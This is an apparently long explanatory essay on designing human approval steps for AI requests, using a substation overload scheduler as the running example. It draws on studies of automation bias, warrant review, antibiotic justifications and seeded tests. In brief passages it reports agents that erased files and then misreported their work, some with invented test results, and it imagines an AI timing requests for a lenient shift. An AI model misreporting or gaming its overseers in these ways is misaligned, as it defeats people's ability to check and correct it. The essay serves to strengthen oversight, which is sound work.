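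The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. If approvers can allow an overload with one click but must fill in a form to refuse it, they will probably let more bad requests through.

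None of these recent experiments took place in a control room. The medical experts' situation was probably the closest to an approver's, because they were professionals judging physical evidence while also seeing an AI's figure.

### When explanations help

Hossain and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations can increase over-reliance unless they make advice easier to check. Two experiments they cite had nearly opposite results.

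Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI about as accurate as they were to help with tasks such as judging whether reviews were positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but explanations didn't improve their performance further.

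Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the AI's explanation made errors quick to spot. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and defer when the effort seems too great.

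The results may conflict because the tasks differed. Checking a plausible argument about a law school question can take as long as answering the question, but a route that runs through a wall is obviously wrong. In a transformer request, "cooling is adequate for the planned load" is reassuring but gives the approver nothing to check. If the request instead includes "this forecast assumes six working fans", the approver can spot the error as soon as they see that the controller shows five.

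Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an interface helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also raised their false confidence. Research by Anthropic suggests that a language model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. An approver could therefore verify every step of the AI's explanation and still not know why it asked for 115 MVA.

### Judging before seeing the request

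Another approach is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people, along with two other ways of making them think before accepting advice. As a group, the three methods reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. But people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so approvers who handle many requests might press for their removal.

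Making a judgement before seeing the AI's does not always keep people from wrongly deferring to it. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all made their own estimates first but still abandoned 38 correct judgements.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice might also make people hold on to a bad first judgement. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the US public and a group of West Point cadets made an initial identification before they saw an AI's advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. An approver with the same tendency would cut off customers unnecessarily by rejecting justified requests. However, everyone who received advice in these two studies judged first, so neither study can show whether judging first helped or hurt.

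For exceedance requests, having approvers make their own judgment before they see the AI's figure makes sense if they have independent evidence and enough time to use it. The controller could show the load, oil temperature, fan status and outdoor temperature, ask what load the approver would accept for the next 45 minutes, and reveal the AI's figure only after the approver answers. If the approver answers 106 MVA and the AI has requested 115, the difference may come from information that only one of them has taken into account.

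An approver who has seen only the AI's forecast would be guessing. There may also be no time to get an independent figure when several requests arrive together. A table of emergency ratings that engineers have calculated in advance could then supply one.

### Showing consequences instead of commands

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial use asked people to approve individual actions as of April 2026. The content of approval prompts was the problem in 31 of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

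The same reports give reason not to rely on an agent's own account. Where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. People posted these reports because something had gone wrong, so the percentages do not measure how often agents misreport their work in general. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover files or other data.

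The researchers' remedy is a file system that tracks what a command actually does and holds back the agent's changes until the user has seen which files were altered, deleted or renamed. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still held for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less.

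Some actions need review beforehand because their effects can't be reversed. Once an agent has read a secret password, that can't be undone, so the file system asks the user before allowing access. An overload can also cause permanent damage, so the substation's controller has to use its own readings to predict the consequences before the approver decides.

Hossain and colleagues designed their fuller approval prompt around consequences. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor "report.csv". The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent has copied the raw invoices into the file. A separate monitor records where the contents came from, so the prompt can state this without relying on the agent's description. The researchers also tested two prompts between this one and the conventional one, which show how much of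 the improvement came from the added facts. Each of the four versions had 20 users, who made 12 decisions each.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
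| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organising those facts around the consequence had a less certain benefit. After statistical adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether or not the facts were organised this way. A transformer request can involve a similar chain, such as when an earlier overload warmed the oil, a fan then failed and the evening stayed hotter than forecast.

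The volunteers found both fuller versions more demanding than the short description. Control room operators who get three requests per shift can make that extra effort more easily than a programmer who gets dozens of prompts an hour.

### What the approver should see

A prompt for an exceedance request has to contain more than the fields the controller requires. It should show sensor readings that do not come from the AI, the predicted physical effect of approving, whether anyone can reverse that effect, and what will happen if the approver refuses. The consequences of refusal should be specific, because "15 MVA of load reduction" does not convey that a dialysis clinic will lose power.

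Each figure should also show its source, so that the approver can at least see which parts of a request are based only on the AI's account. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias, but that diagnosis is uncertain because it is not public how the analyst used the AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

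A bare prompt for the transformer would read:

> The AI scheduler requests a temporary overload of the transformer. Allow?

The approver could only guess at an answer. In the version below, all the equipment figures are invented.

| Part of the prompt | What the approver reads at 17:50 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Carry 115 MVA from 18:10 to 18:55. The normal limit is 100 MVA. | AI |
| Condition now | Load 96 MVA. Oil 78 °C. Fans running: 5 of 6. One stopped at 12:04. | Controller's sensors |
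| Conflict | The AI's prediction assumes six fans. | Controller's comparison |
| If you approve | The hottest point reaches 134 °C, 6 degrees below the trip. The overload uses about 12 hours of insulation life. | Controller's calculation |
| The AI's prediction | The hottest point reaches 128 °C. The overload uses about six hours of insulation life. | AI |
| Can you reverse it? | You can cut the load within five minutes. Insulation damage is permanent. | Engineering data |
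| If you refuse, or do not answer by 18:05 | About 5,000 homes at a time lose power, in rotation, until the peak passes. Hospitals keep their supply. One dialysis clinic does not. | Switching plan and customer register |
| Not known | Moisture in the insulation. The last test was four years ago. | Maintenance records |
| Reason given | Evening peak, with no spare capacity on neighbouring transformers. | AI, and the controller's load readings agree |

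The approver can now see that the AI's prediction depends on a fan that stopped at noon. With five fans, the controller's prediction for the hottest point rises by 6 degrees. The extra ageing is still small, but the narrower margin below the trip temperature matters more, because an evening slightly hotter than forecast could cut off all 115 MVA. The approver might send a technician to restart the fan, warn the dialysis clinic, and refuse the request unless the fan is running by 18:05.

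The prompt shows the controller's readings before the AI's prediction, so that the approver starts with the state of the equipment, and it puts the AI's reason last. It does not recommend an answer, and "approve" and "refuse" should take the same number of clicks. These choices are inferences from experiments on deference with students, medical experts and software users, and they need testing on people who run substations.

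The prompt also moves some of the approver's trust from the AI to the controller. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent. Their own monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the screen would not warn a reviewer about a violation the monitor missed. In the substation, an oil sensor that reads 10 degrees low would make both the controller's reading and its calculation wrong, but the two would still agree. The line for unknowns helps only with gaps that someone thought to list. Before a large overload, the approver could therefore ask a technician at the substation to read the thermometer dial on the transformer's tank, if the dial has its own sensor.

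## Rubber-stamping, and whether written reasons or a second approver prevent it

An approver may notice the stopped fan, understand that it narrows the margin below the trip temperature, and still approve the overload because the organisation makes it hard to refuse. Suppose the deadline is four minutes away, managers rank control rooms by how many customers lose power, and the last person to refuse a request spent the next morning explaining it to a director.

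Rubber-stamping is routinely giving formal approval without examining the request, in an organisation that tolerates or rewards the practice. Some approvers have no time to examine requests. Others stop examining them once they learn that nothing they find will change the answer. Because the problem lies in the organisation, replacing the approver will not end it.

One way to tell rubber-stamping from habituation is to imagine a rested approver who has never seen the prompt but works under the same deadlines, targets and managers. If this newcomer would soon approve requests just as readily, the working conditions are the cause. If the newcomer would examine the requests and refuse some of them, repetition had probably dulled the first approver's attention. The newcomer may need a few weeks on the job before the comparison is fair, because it takes time to learn the consequences of refusing.

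A newcomer might also approve everything because the AI's account is convincing or because danger is rare. To test whether pressure is a cause, a grid company can keep the same approver but double the time allowed for each decision, or have managers question approvals as often as refusals. If the approver then catches more unsafe requests, pressure was part of the problem.

### Search warrants approved in three minutes

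US judges who review search warrant applications do a job much like an approver's. A police officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of facts, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for expecting the search to find evidence of a crime. The judge normally hears only from the police and often has to decide quickly.

Utah's electronic warrant system records when a judge first opens an application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used these records to analyse 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020.

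| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median time | Slowest quarter took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 57 seconds | 2 min 50 s | 5 min 13 s |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2 min 33 s | 6 min 54 s | 11 min 58 s |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 30 seconds | 6 min 32 s | 19 min 6 s |
| All | 33,465 | 57 seconds | 3 min 3 s | 5 min 54 s |

Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% after officers revised and resubmitted some of them, not counting withdrawn applications. The times overstate how long judges spent reading, because they include opening the file and preparing the warrant.

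One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time search based on an affidavit of nearly 2,700 words. Reading all of it in that time would have required about 3,500 words a minute, roughly 15 times an adult's usual speed. Judges can skip standard passages, and experienced lawyers read legal documents faster than other people. Even so, de Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for a rose gold iPhone with a broken screen protector. The warrant named neither an owner nor a place, so its wording allowed police to seize anyone's phone that fitted the description. The judge had apparently reused the officer's text from the form.

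Quick approvals may still be correct, because probable cause is a low standard and officers have good reason to submit applications that will pass. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with weak grounds, but they could not tell what share of all applications judges should have denied. They also could not compare approved applications with denied ones, because the system did not keep the text of those denied.

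The researchers reject the idea that Utah's judges approve everything as a pure formality. Judges denied over 2,000 applications and spent more than twice as long on them as on approvals. Within the same district, some judges approved nearly everything while others approved less than 80%. The outcome therefore sometimes depended on the judge, and not only on working conditions.

Volume does not explain much either, at least for the average judge, who reviewed about 280 applications in 34 months, or two a week. One judge, however, reviewed 4,015. Review time was about 13 seconds shorter for each additional year a judge had served. This could be habituation, but senior judges may also be more skilled or able to choose shifts with simpler cases.

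However, the courts tolerated hasty review. Judges did not routinely learn whether the searches they approved had found anything. Defendants can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but in an older study of 7,500 cases from three states, courts excluded physical evidence in only 0.69%. The judges also dealt with the same officers repeatedly and may have wanted to stay on good terms with them. Judges who heard about the findings were shocked that any review could take less than a minute, so the courts had evidently not been tracking review times.

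Some officers told the researchers that they held applications back until a more favourable judge came on shift. An AI could do the same by waiting for the 18:30 shift change, so the substation's controller shows earlier refusals to the next approver.

Tech Policy Press' *electronic warrants undermine our rights* argues that the time and energy officers once spent reaching a judge discouraged weak requests, and that electronic systems removed this useful obstacle. In Utah, warrant applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019, although de Figueiredo and colleagues think the growth of digital evidence contributed. Review was already fast before the software. A 1985 study of 84 in-person warrant proceedings found a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds. Sending a request takes no effort for an AI, so a request budget has to discourage weak requests instead.

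The researchers doubt that a minimum review time would work, because it would make officers wait longer without making judges read the applications. They prefer random audits, in which other judges review a sample of decisions, and panels for the warrants that could do the most harm.

### Oversight that reassures without protecting

A hasty approval step may be worse than none if it persuades people to trust a system they would otherwise have rejected. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, after surveying 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some forbid decisions based solely on automation, some require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes from research on automation that people cannot reliably do what any of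 these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe enough to use.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court on COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court let judges consult the scores when sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of the man who had challenged the program, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular. He argues that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if it may change one, the protection depends on judges noticing when the score is wrong.

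The same reasoning could lead a grid company to buy a worse AI scheduler. Suppose the company's approver catches half of all unsafe requests. If the scheduler makes 10 unsafe requests in every 1,000, five get through. If the company relies on the approver and buys a cheaper scheduler that makes 30, then 15 get through. That is more than the 10 that would get through with the better scheduler and no approver.

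Green also objects to judging oversight by how often people disagree with the machine, though some official guidance treats near-constant agreement as a sign that no human is really deciding. People often override good advice and accept bad advice, so more disagreement does not mean better decisions. If a grid company set its approvers a quota of refusals, they could meet it by refusing safe requests on mild evenings, when few customers would complain.

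There are good replies to Green. He calls it an open question how far better design could improve human oversight, and some designs do help, such as the fuller prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. A substation controller also has better evidence than a judge predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, because the controller can measure oil temperature. Independent protection may also limit the damage if everyone gets it wrong. An imperfect approver is still useful if having one does not lead the owner to take greater risks.

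Green would let a public agency use an algorithm under human oversight, but only after the agency has justified it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and the proposal has passed public review and approval. A grid company could justify its scheduler in the same way, by measuring how often the scheduler's requests are unsafe and how many of those its approvers catch. Laws that require human oversight do not set a figure for either.

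### Who takes the blame

Green's second objection is that human oversight moves responsibility from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the vendors had decided to use the system, Green considers them more responsible than the investigators.

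*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

Her main industrial case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers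 had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but criticizes accounts that stop there. One could object that shielding operators from blame would remove a reason to be careful. Pilots who felt accountable checked their automation more often, although feeling accountable may not have been the cause. The objection is strongest when an approver had the time, information and authority to refuse but signed without reviewing the request.

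People should therefore be held accountable for what they controlled. If a substation overload goes wrong, the log will show that a named approver granted it at 18:04. An investigator also needs a record that the AI sent the request at 18:03, that 15 alarms were active, that the company had not staffed the reserve desk, and whose decisions led to these conditions. Without that record, the approver is the easiest person to blame, and a company that can always blame the approver has little reason to change the conditions that led to the approval.

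### Written reasons and antibiotics

Many organisations try to prevent careless approval by asking approvers to write down a reason. This slows them down, and they may think harder if colleagues will read what they write. The best evidence comes from *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), a randomised trial with 248 clinicians in 47 US practices, by Daniella Meeker and colleagues.

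The trial concerned infections that antibiotics do not help, such as colds. In one group of practices, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for such an infection were asked to type a justification, which would appear in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, "no justification given" would appear instead, and neither would appear if they cancelled the order.

Clinicians in these practices cut their antibiotic prescribing from 23.2% of the relevant visits to 5.2% by the end of the trial. But prescribing also fell by about 11 percentage points in the control practices, where clinicians had received the same education about antibiotics and knew that researchers were watching. The justification therefore accounts for a reduction of about 7 percentage points, which is still large compared with the control practices' final rate.

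An earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows why the control group matters. Prescribing for the same kind of infection fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the researchers could not link the fall to written justifications or to either of the other two methods they tested. The pilot covered only about 3,100 visits in its intervention year, so it could have missed a real effect.

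The effect in the main trial faded once the prompts stopped. According to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, inappropriate prescribing in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the following year, while the control group's rate fell from 14% to 12%. The rate rose less, from 4.8% to 6.3%, in a group that had received messages comparing their prescribing with their peers'. Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports the researchers' suggestion that peer comparison made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image, whereas the justifications depended on the prompts.

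A control room could compare its approvers too, by how many unsafe requests each one caught, although the company would need a way to find that out. Comparing them by how many customers each one cut off would instead encourage rubber-stamping.

### What people write

Written justifications are often uninformative. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (Brown, Zelch and colleagues, 2022) examined 560 reasons that 50 clinicians in Chicago had typed to get past alerts about opioids, risky drug combinations and unnecessary tests. The average reason was 29 characters long, or about five words. Some clinicians wrote only "discussed", and one wrote "covering for Dr. X". In about a third of cases, clinicians wrote nothing and let the record show that they had given no justification.

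Three physicians rated whether each reason made the decision look appropriate. They rated 65% as uncertain because the text did not contain enough information to judge. They saw only the text, and the patients' full records might have settled many of these cases.

Short or vague reasons do not prove that the requirement failed. Clinicians who reconsidered and cancelled an order left no reason behind, so the recorded reasons cover only decisions that the prompt did not change. Most of the benefit of requiring a reason comes from the cancelled orders. The recorded reasons can still help to improve the alerts. If clinicians keep giving the same good reason, the software can stop prompting for one in those cases.

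### A password from the pharmacist

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan required much more of doctors than filling in a text box. When a doctor ordered two drugs whose official package information warned against combining them, the software blocked the order. To continue, the doctor had to get a password, which changed every day, from a hospital pharmacist and then click a button to give a reason.

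*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examined a year of drug interaction alerts. Counting repeated alerts for the same doctor, patient and pair of drugs as one reduced the total from 1,449 to 170. Doctors cancelled the order in 59 of these cases and overrode the alert in the other 111 (65.3%). They could select a button for a reason such as an emergency, a modified dose or a long interval between the two drugs, but nearly all chose "others".

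Alarm fatigue is an unlikely explanation. The hospital had about 550 doctors, so even the full 1,449 alerts averaged fewer than three per doctor in a year. A doctor also can't phone a pharmacist by reflex. Nasuhara and colleagues conclude that the doctors who went ahead knew about the warning, and suggest that the uninformative reasons may reflect negligence. The doctors may also have felt they had already explained themselves to the pharmacist, and clicked whatever would finish the order.

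The overrides may have been justified. The most common pair was a statin with a fibrate, both of which lower fats in the blood. Taking them together increases the risk of muscle damage, but a doctor may decide that a patient needs both and monitor for it. Doctors overrode 35 of the 43 alerts for this pair. They cancelled four orders that combined the antifungal drug voriconazole with the sedative triazolam, which the researchers class as a high-risk pair. The patients' records showed no harm from the overridden combinations up to 28 months later. But with only 111 cases, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3%, and records can miss side effects.

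The American trial and the Japanese study measured different things, so their results don't show that written reasons work better than a password. The trial measured antibiotic prescriptions as a share of all relevant visits, including those where the clinician never began an order, while the Japanese study counted only orders that had already triggered an alert. The Japanese study also had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 170 orders would have gone ahead without the password.

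The decisions also differed. Antibiotics are almost never the right treatment for a cold, so a clinician who prescribes one has trouble writing a good reason. A doctor at Hokkaido often had a good reason to continue. The American clinicians also had to write a reason that colleagues could read, while the Japanese doctors could click "others".

For exceedance requests, the better model is a short written reason that cites evidence. The prompt could require the approver to name the reading that shows the windings will stay below their trip temperature. The approver should write the answer without a draft from the AI, since the iPhone warrant shows what can happen when the person deciding reuses the applicant's text. Requiring a reason only for refusals would be a mistake, because it would make approval the easier choice.

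Written reasons do not remove organisational pressure to approve requests. The clinicians in the antibiotic trial may have had patients who wanted antibiotics, but they had no manager who wanted them to prescribe more. In a company that rewards approvals, a reason such as "needed to maintain supply" would satisfy everyone who read it. Written reasons can prevent rubber-stamping only if someone who can change staffing, deadlines or targets reads them and is willing to object.

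### Adding a second approver

Requiring a second approval can stop more unsafe requests, but it can also block more safe ones. The approver in the earlier example catches 80% of unsafe requests and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones. If a second approver is equally good and makes unrelated errors, both will approve an unsafe request only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But because either approver can refuse a request, the share of safe requests refused rises from 10% to 19%.

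The table uses the same 1,000 requests as before, 10 of them unsafe. *D* is again the harm from refusing a safe request and *U* the harm from approving an unsafe one. In the last row, each approver relies a little on the other, so each catches only 55% of unsafe requests and refuses 5% of safe ones.

| Who decides | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Total harm if *U* = 1,000*D* | Total harm if *U* = 5*D* |
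|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 2 | 99 | 2,100*D* | 109*D* |
| Two with unrelated errors | 0.4 | 188 | 588*D* | 190*D* |
| Two, where the second copies the first | 2 | 99 | 2,100*D* | 109*D* |
| Two who each relax | 2 | 97 | About 2,100*D* | 107*D* |

When an unsafe overload could burn down the substation, an independent second approver removes almost three-quarters of the harm. When the substation's protection limits the damage, a second approver does more harm than good by cutting off more customers. If the second approver copies the first, or if both become less careful, two approvers do no better than one, and the company still pays for both.

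In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan explains why backups, such as extra guards at nuclear facilities, may not improve safety. One fault can defeat several guards at once, and each additional guard might be a thief or saboteur. Guards may also make less effort because they expect others to do the work, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks. This last problem is similar to Green's concern about false security, since a company with two approvers may be tempted to let the AI ask for larger overloads.

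Experiments support the concern about effort. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Dietlind Cymek found that people who monitored an automated system with a partner checked it less than people working alone. Pairs also did not clearly resist automation bias better than individuals in Skitka's simulated flights or in later research with professional pilots. Both members of a crew see the same automated message, so it can mislead them both.

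### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check high-risk medicines. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and found too little good research to conclude that two checks prevent more errors than one. Most studies comparing single and double checking did not establish whether the second nurse had checked independently.

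Westbrook, Li and colleagues then watched nurses give medicines at a children's hospital for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021). The nurses nearly always did the required double-check, but it was rarely independent. Usually, the first nurse told the second what to expect, for example by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation. These checks were not associated with fewer errors than single checks. Nurses made fewer errors when they double-checked a medicine without being required to. They may have been more attentive when the check was their own idea, or the nurses who chose to double-check may have been more careful in general.

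A simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018) gave a more encouraging result. Emergency and intensive care nurses prepared medicines with planted errors, either alone or with a second nurse. Nurses with a partner were better at noticing that a vial contained the wrong drug, which they could see from the label. Most of them still missed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, which takes a calculation to discover. A second person seems to help most when the error is easy to see. In the substation, a second approver may well notice "Fans running: 5 of 6" but is less likely to recalculate the temperature of the windings.

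### What makes a second check independent

Two approvers need different information, or at least separate ways of getting it. If both rely on the AI's forecast, one error in it can mislead both. Choosing the second approver from a separate institution is not enough, as Utah's warrant judges show. The constitution requires them to be neutral and detached from the police, but their evidence is normally the officer's own affidavit. Hawaii's false missile alert shows how much different information can help. Colleagues of the officer who sent it had understood that it was a drill, so if the system had required one of them to agree, that person would have had a reason to refuse.

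The second approver should also decide before learning what the first one thinks. In the substation, each could look at the controller's readings on a separate screen and enter the highest load they would accept. If one entered 115 MVA and the other 106, the controller would allow only 106 until they discussed the difference. This avoids the hospital habit of reading out an answer for confirmation. The method has not been tried in control rooms, and two people with the same training may still make the same mistake.

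A second approver is also no safeguard if rank or incentives prevent them from refusing. A junior operator who has to countersign a supervisor's approval can hardly refuse. Two people of equal rank can be under the same pressure if they share a manager and a target for keeping customers connected. A grid company could choose as its second approver a duty engineer who reports to the head of asset safety and whose pay does not depend on power cuts. At Hokkaido, the pharmacist and the doctor belonged to different departments, which helps. But the hospital recorded only that pharmacists had issued passwords, so it is unclear whether they questioned the orders or ever withheld a password.

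A second approval also takes time. If each approver independently misses the deadline for one request in ten, 19% of requests will fail for lack of at least one answer. On a hot evening, both are likely to be busy at once, and many more requests could fail. The company could reserve the second approval for the highest-stakes requests, such as loads above 110 MVA or cases where the controller's prediction is much worse than the AI's. It would also have to staff the second desk on the evenings when everyone is already working.

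## Testing the approval step and adding an automated reviewer

A grid company that pays for a second approver will want to know whether adding one stops more unsafe requests. Signatures and approval rates cannot show this, because careful and inattentive approvers can produce the same log. The company needs to measure the share of unsafe requests its approvers catch.

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which requests were unsafe, and normal operation rarely reveals this. If 1% of requests are unsafe, a control centre that handles 180 requests a month gets about two unsafe ones, and may never learn which they were. The company can address this with seeded requests, which are harmless test requests made to look unsafe. The tester writes the flaw into each request, and so knows it should be rejected.

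The tests need some sound requests too, or an approver who refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Fictitious bombs at airports

Airport security has far more data on seeded tests than any control room. While a screener examines X-ray images of luggage, software occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they suspect a threat, and the system tells them at once whether it was a test. Many countries require this practice, called threat image projection, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

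In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software aimed to add a threat image to 2.9% of cabin bags, and the screeners knew that it was monitoring them. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds that a screener found the smuggled item were nearly 1.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation in the screener's score on the projected images.

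But screeners found a smaller share of the smuggled items (79%) than of the projected ones. The projection score can be used to rank screeners and track changes over time, but it overstates how many real threats they would catch.

One reason is that the software often puts its threats where they are easy to spot. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports an experiment with 83 screeners in which leaving out the simplest bags lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. Artificial-looking images had a smaller effect. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, but without this giveaway the overall detection rate would have been only about one percentage point lower.

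A company could inflate its approvers' scores in the same way by planting absurd test requests, such as one for 124 MVA all night. Its tests should contain flaws that a real unsafe request might have, such as a forecast that assumes one fan too many. The company also needs to replace the tests regularly. Scores at the airport studied by Buser and colleagues rose over the four years, and it is unclear whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

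Seeding also changes how people decide, because it makes danger less rare. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had students search simulated mammograms, 4% of which contained a target. In one condition, two people examined each image. In the other, one person examined each image, and extra images that always contained a target raised the overall share to 44%. When the targets were more realistic, the extra images made people more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one. People probably found more of the targets in the original images, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%.

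Other research on rare targets shows the same pattern. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven methods one team tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. However, Chen and Howe cite two studies in which bursts also helped cytologists and baggage screeners tell targets from harmless items. If seeding only makes approvers warier, it is still useful at the higher stakes (*U* = 1,000*D*) but could do more harm than good at the lower ones (*U* = 5*D*).

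### How many tests are enough

Suppose an approver refuses all 30 of 30 seeded requests. The true miss rate could still be about 10%. If an approver misses a share *m* of unsafe requests, the probability of catching all of *n* tests is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*

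The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 30 tests, the rule gives 10% and the exact calculation gives 9.5%. If the approver misses one of the 30, the upper limit rises to about 15%.

The table applies the rule to the control centre with 180 requests a month. In this example, the company adds seeded requests equal to 3% of that number, close to the airport's share, and ten approvers divide them equally.

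| Miss rate the company wants to rule out | Tests needed, with no misses | Time for the ten approvers together | Time for each approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 30 | 6 months | 4.6 years |
| Above 5% | 60 | 11 months | 9 years |
| Above 1% | 300 | 4.6 years | 46 years |

A single substation with three requests a month would need 28 years for the first row. Pooling results across approvers is faster but can hide a weak approver. If nine of the ten approvers catch everything and the tenth misses half, the group will still get a perfect score one time in eight when each approver is tested three times.

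Comparing individuals takes more tests. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 tests per screener for scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences rather than chance. The number grew to 189 as scores rose and screeners became harder to tell apart. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job. The average screener took 345 tests in half a year, while an approver in the table would need 15 years to take 100.

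Most of the tests therefore have to be run in simulators. Hossain and colleagues collected 960 decisions from their 80 volunteers without using a real system. An approver could judge 30 unsafe and 30 safe requests in three hours, at three minutes each. A simulator can also produce alarm floods and rare faults on demand.

People catch more when danger is common, as radiologists did when half their cases were positive. If only 1% of simulated requests were unsafe, an approver would have to spend 150 hours judging 3,000 requests to see 30 unsafe ones. A simulator score is best treated as an optimistic estimate and checked with a few live tests. If approvers refuse 95% of unsafe requests in the simulator but only 20 of 30 in the control room, they probably know what to look for, and the company should first examine deadlines, staffing and targets.

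### Seeding requests in a live control room

The European Union's aviation security rules (2023) for testing X-ray screeners are a useful starting point for testing the approval step. Screeners must not be warned that a test is coming, but they must see a message after they respond or fail to respond. Tests must not impair the X-ray equipment. Only authorised people may manage the system, and an administrator is responsible for its configuration. The system must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months.

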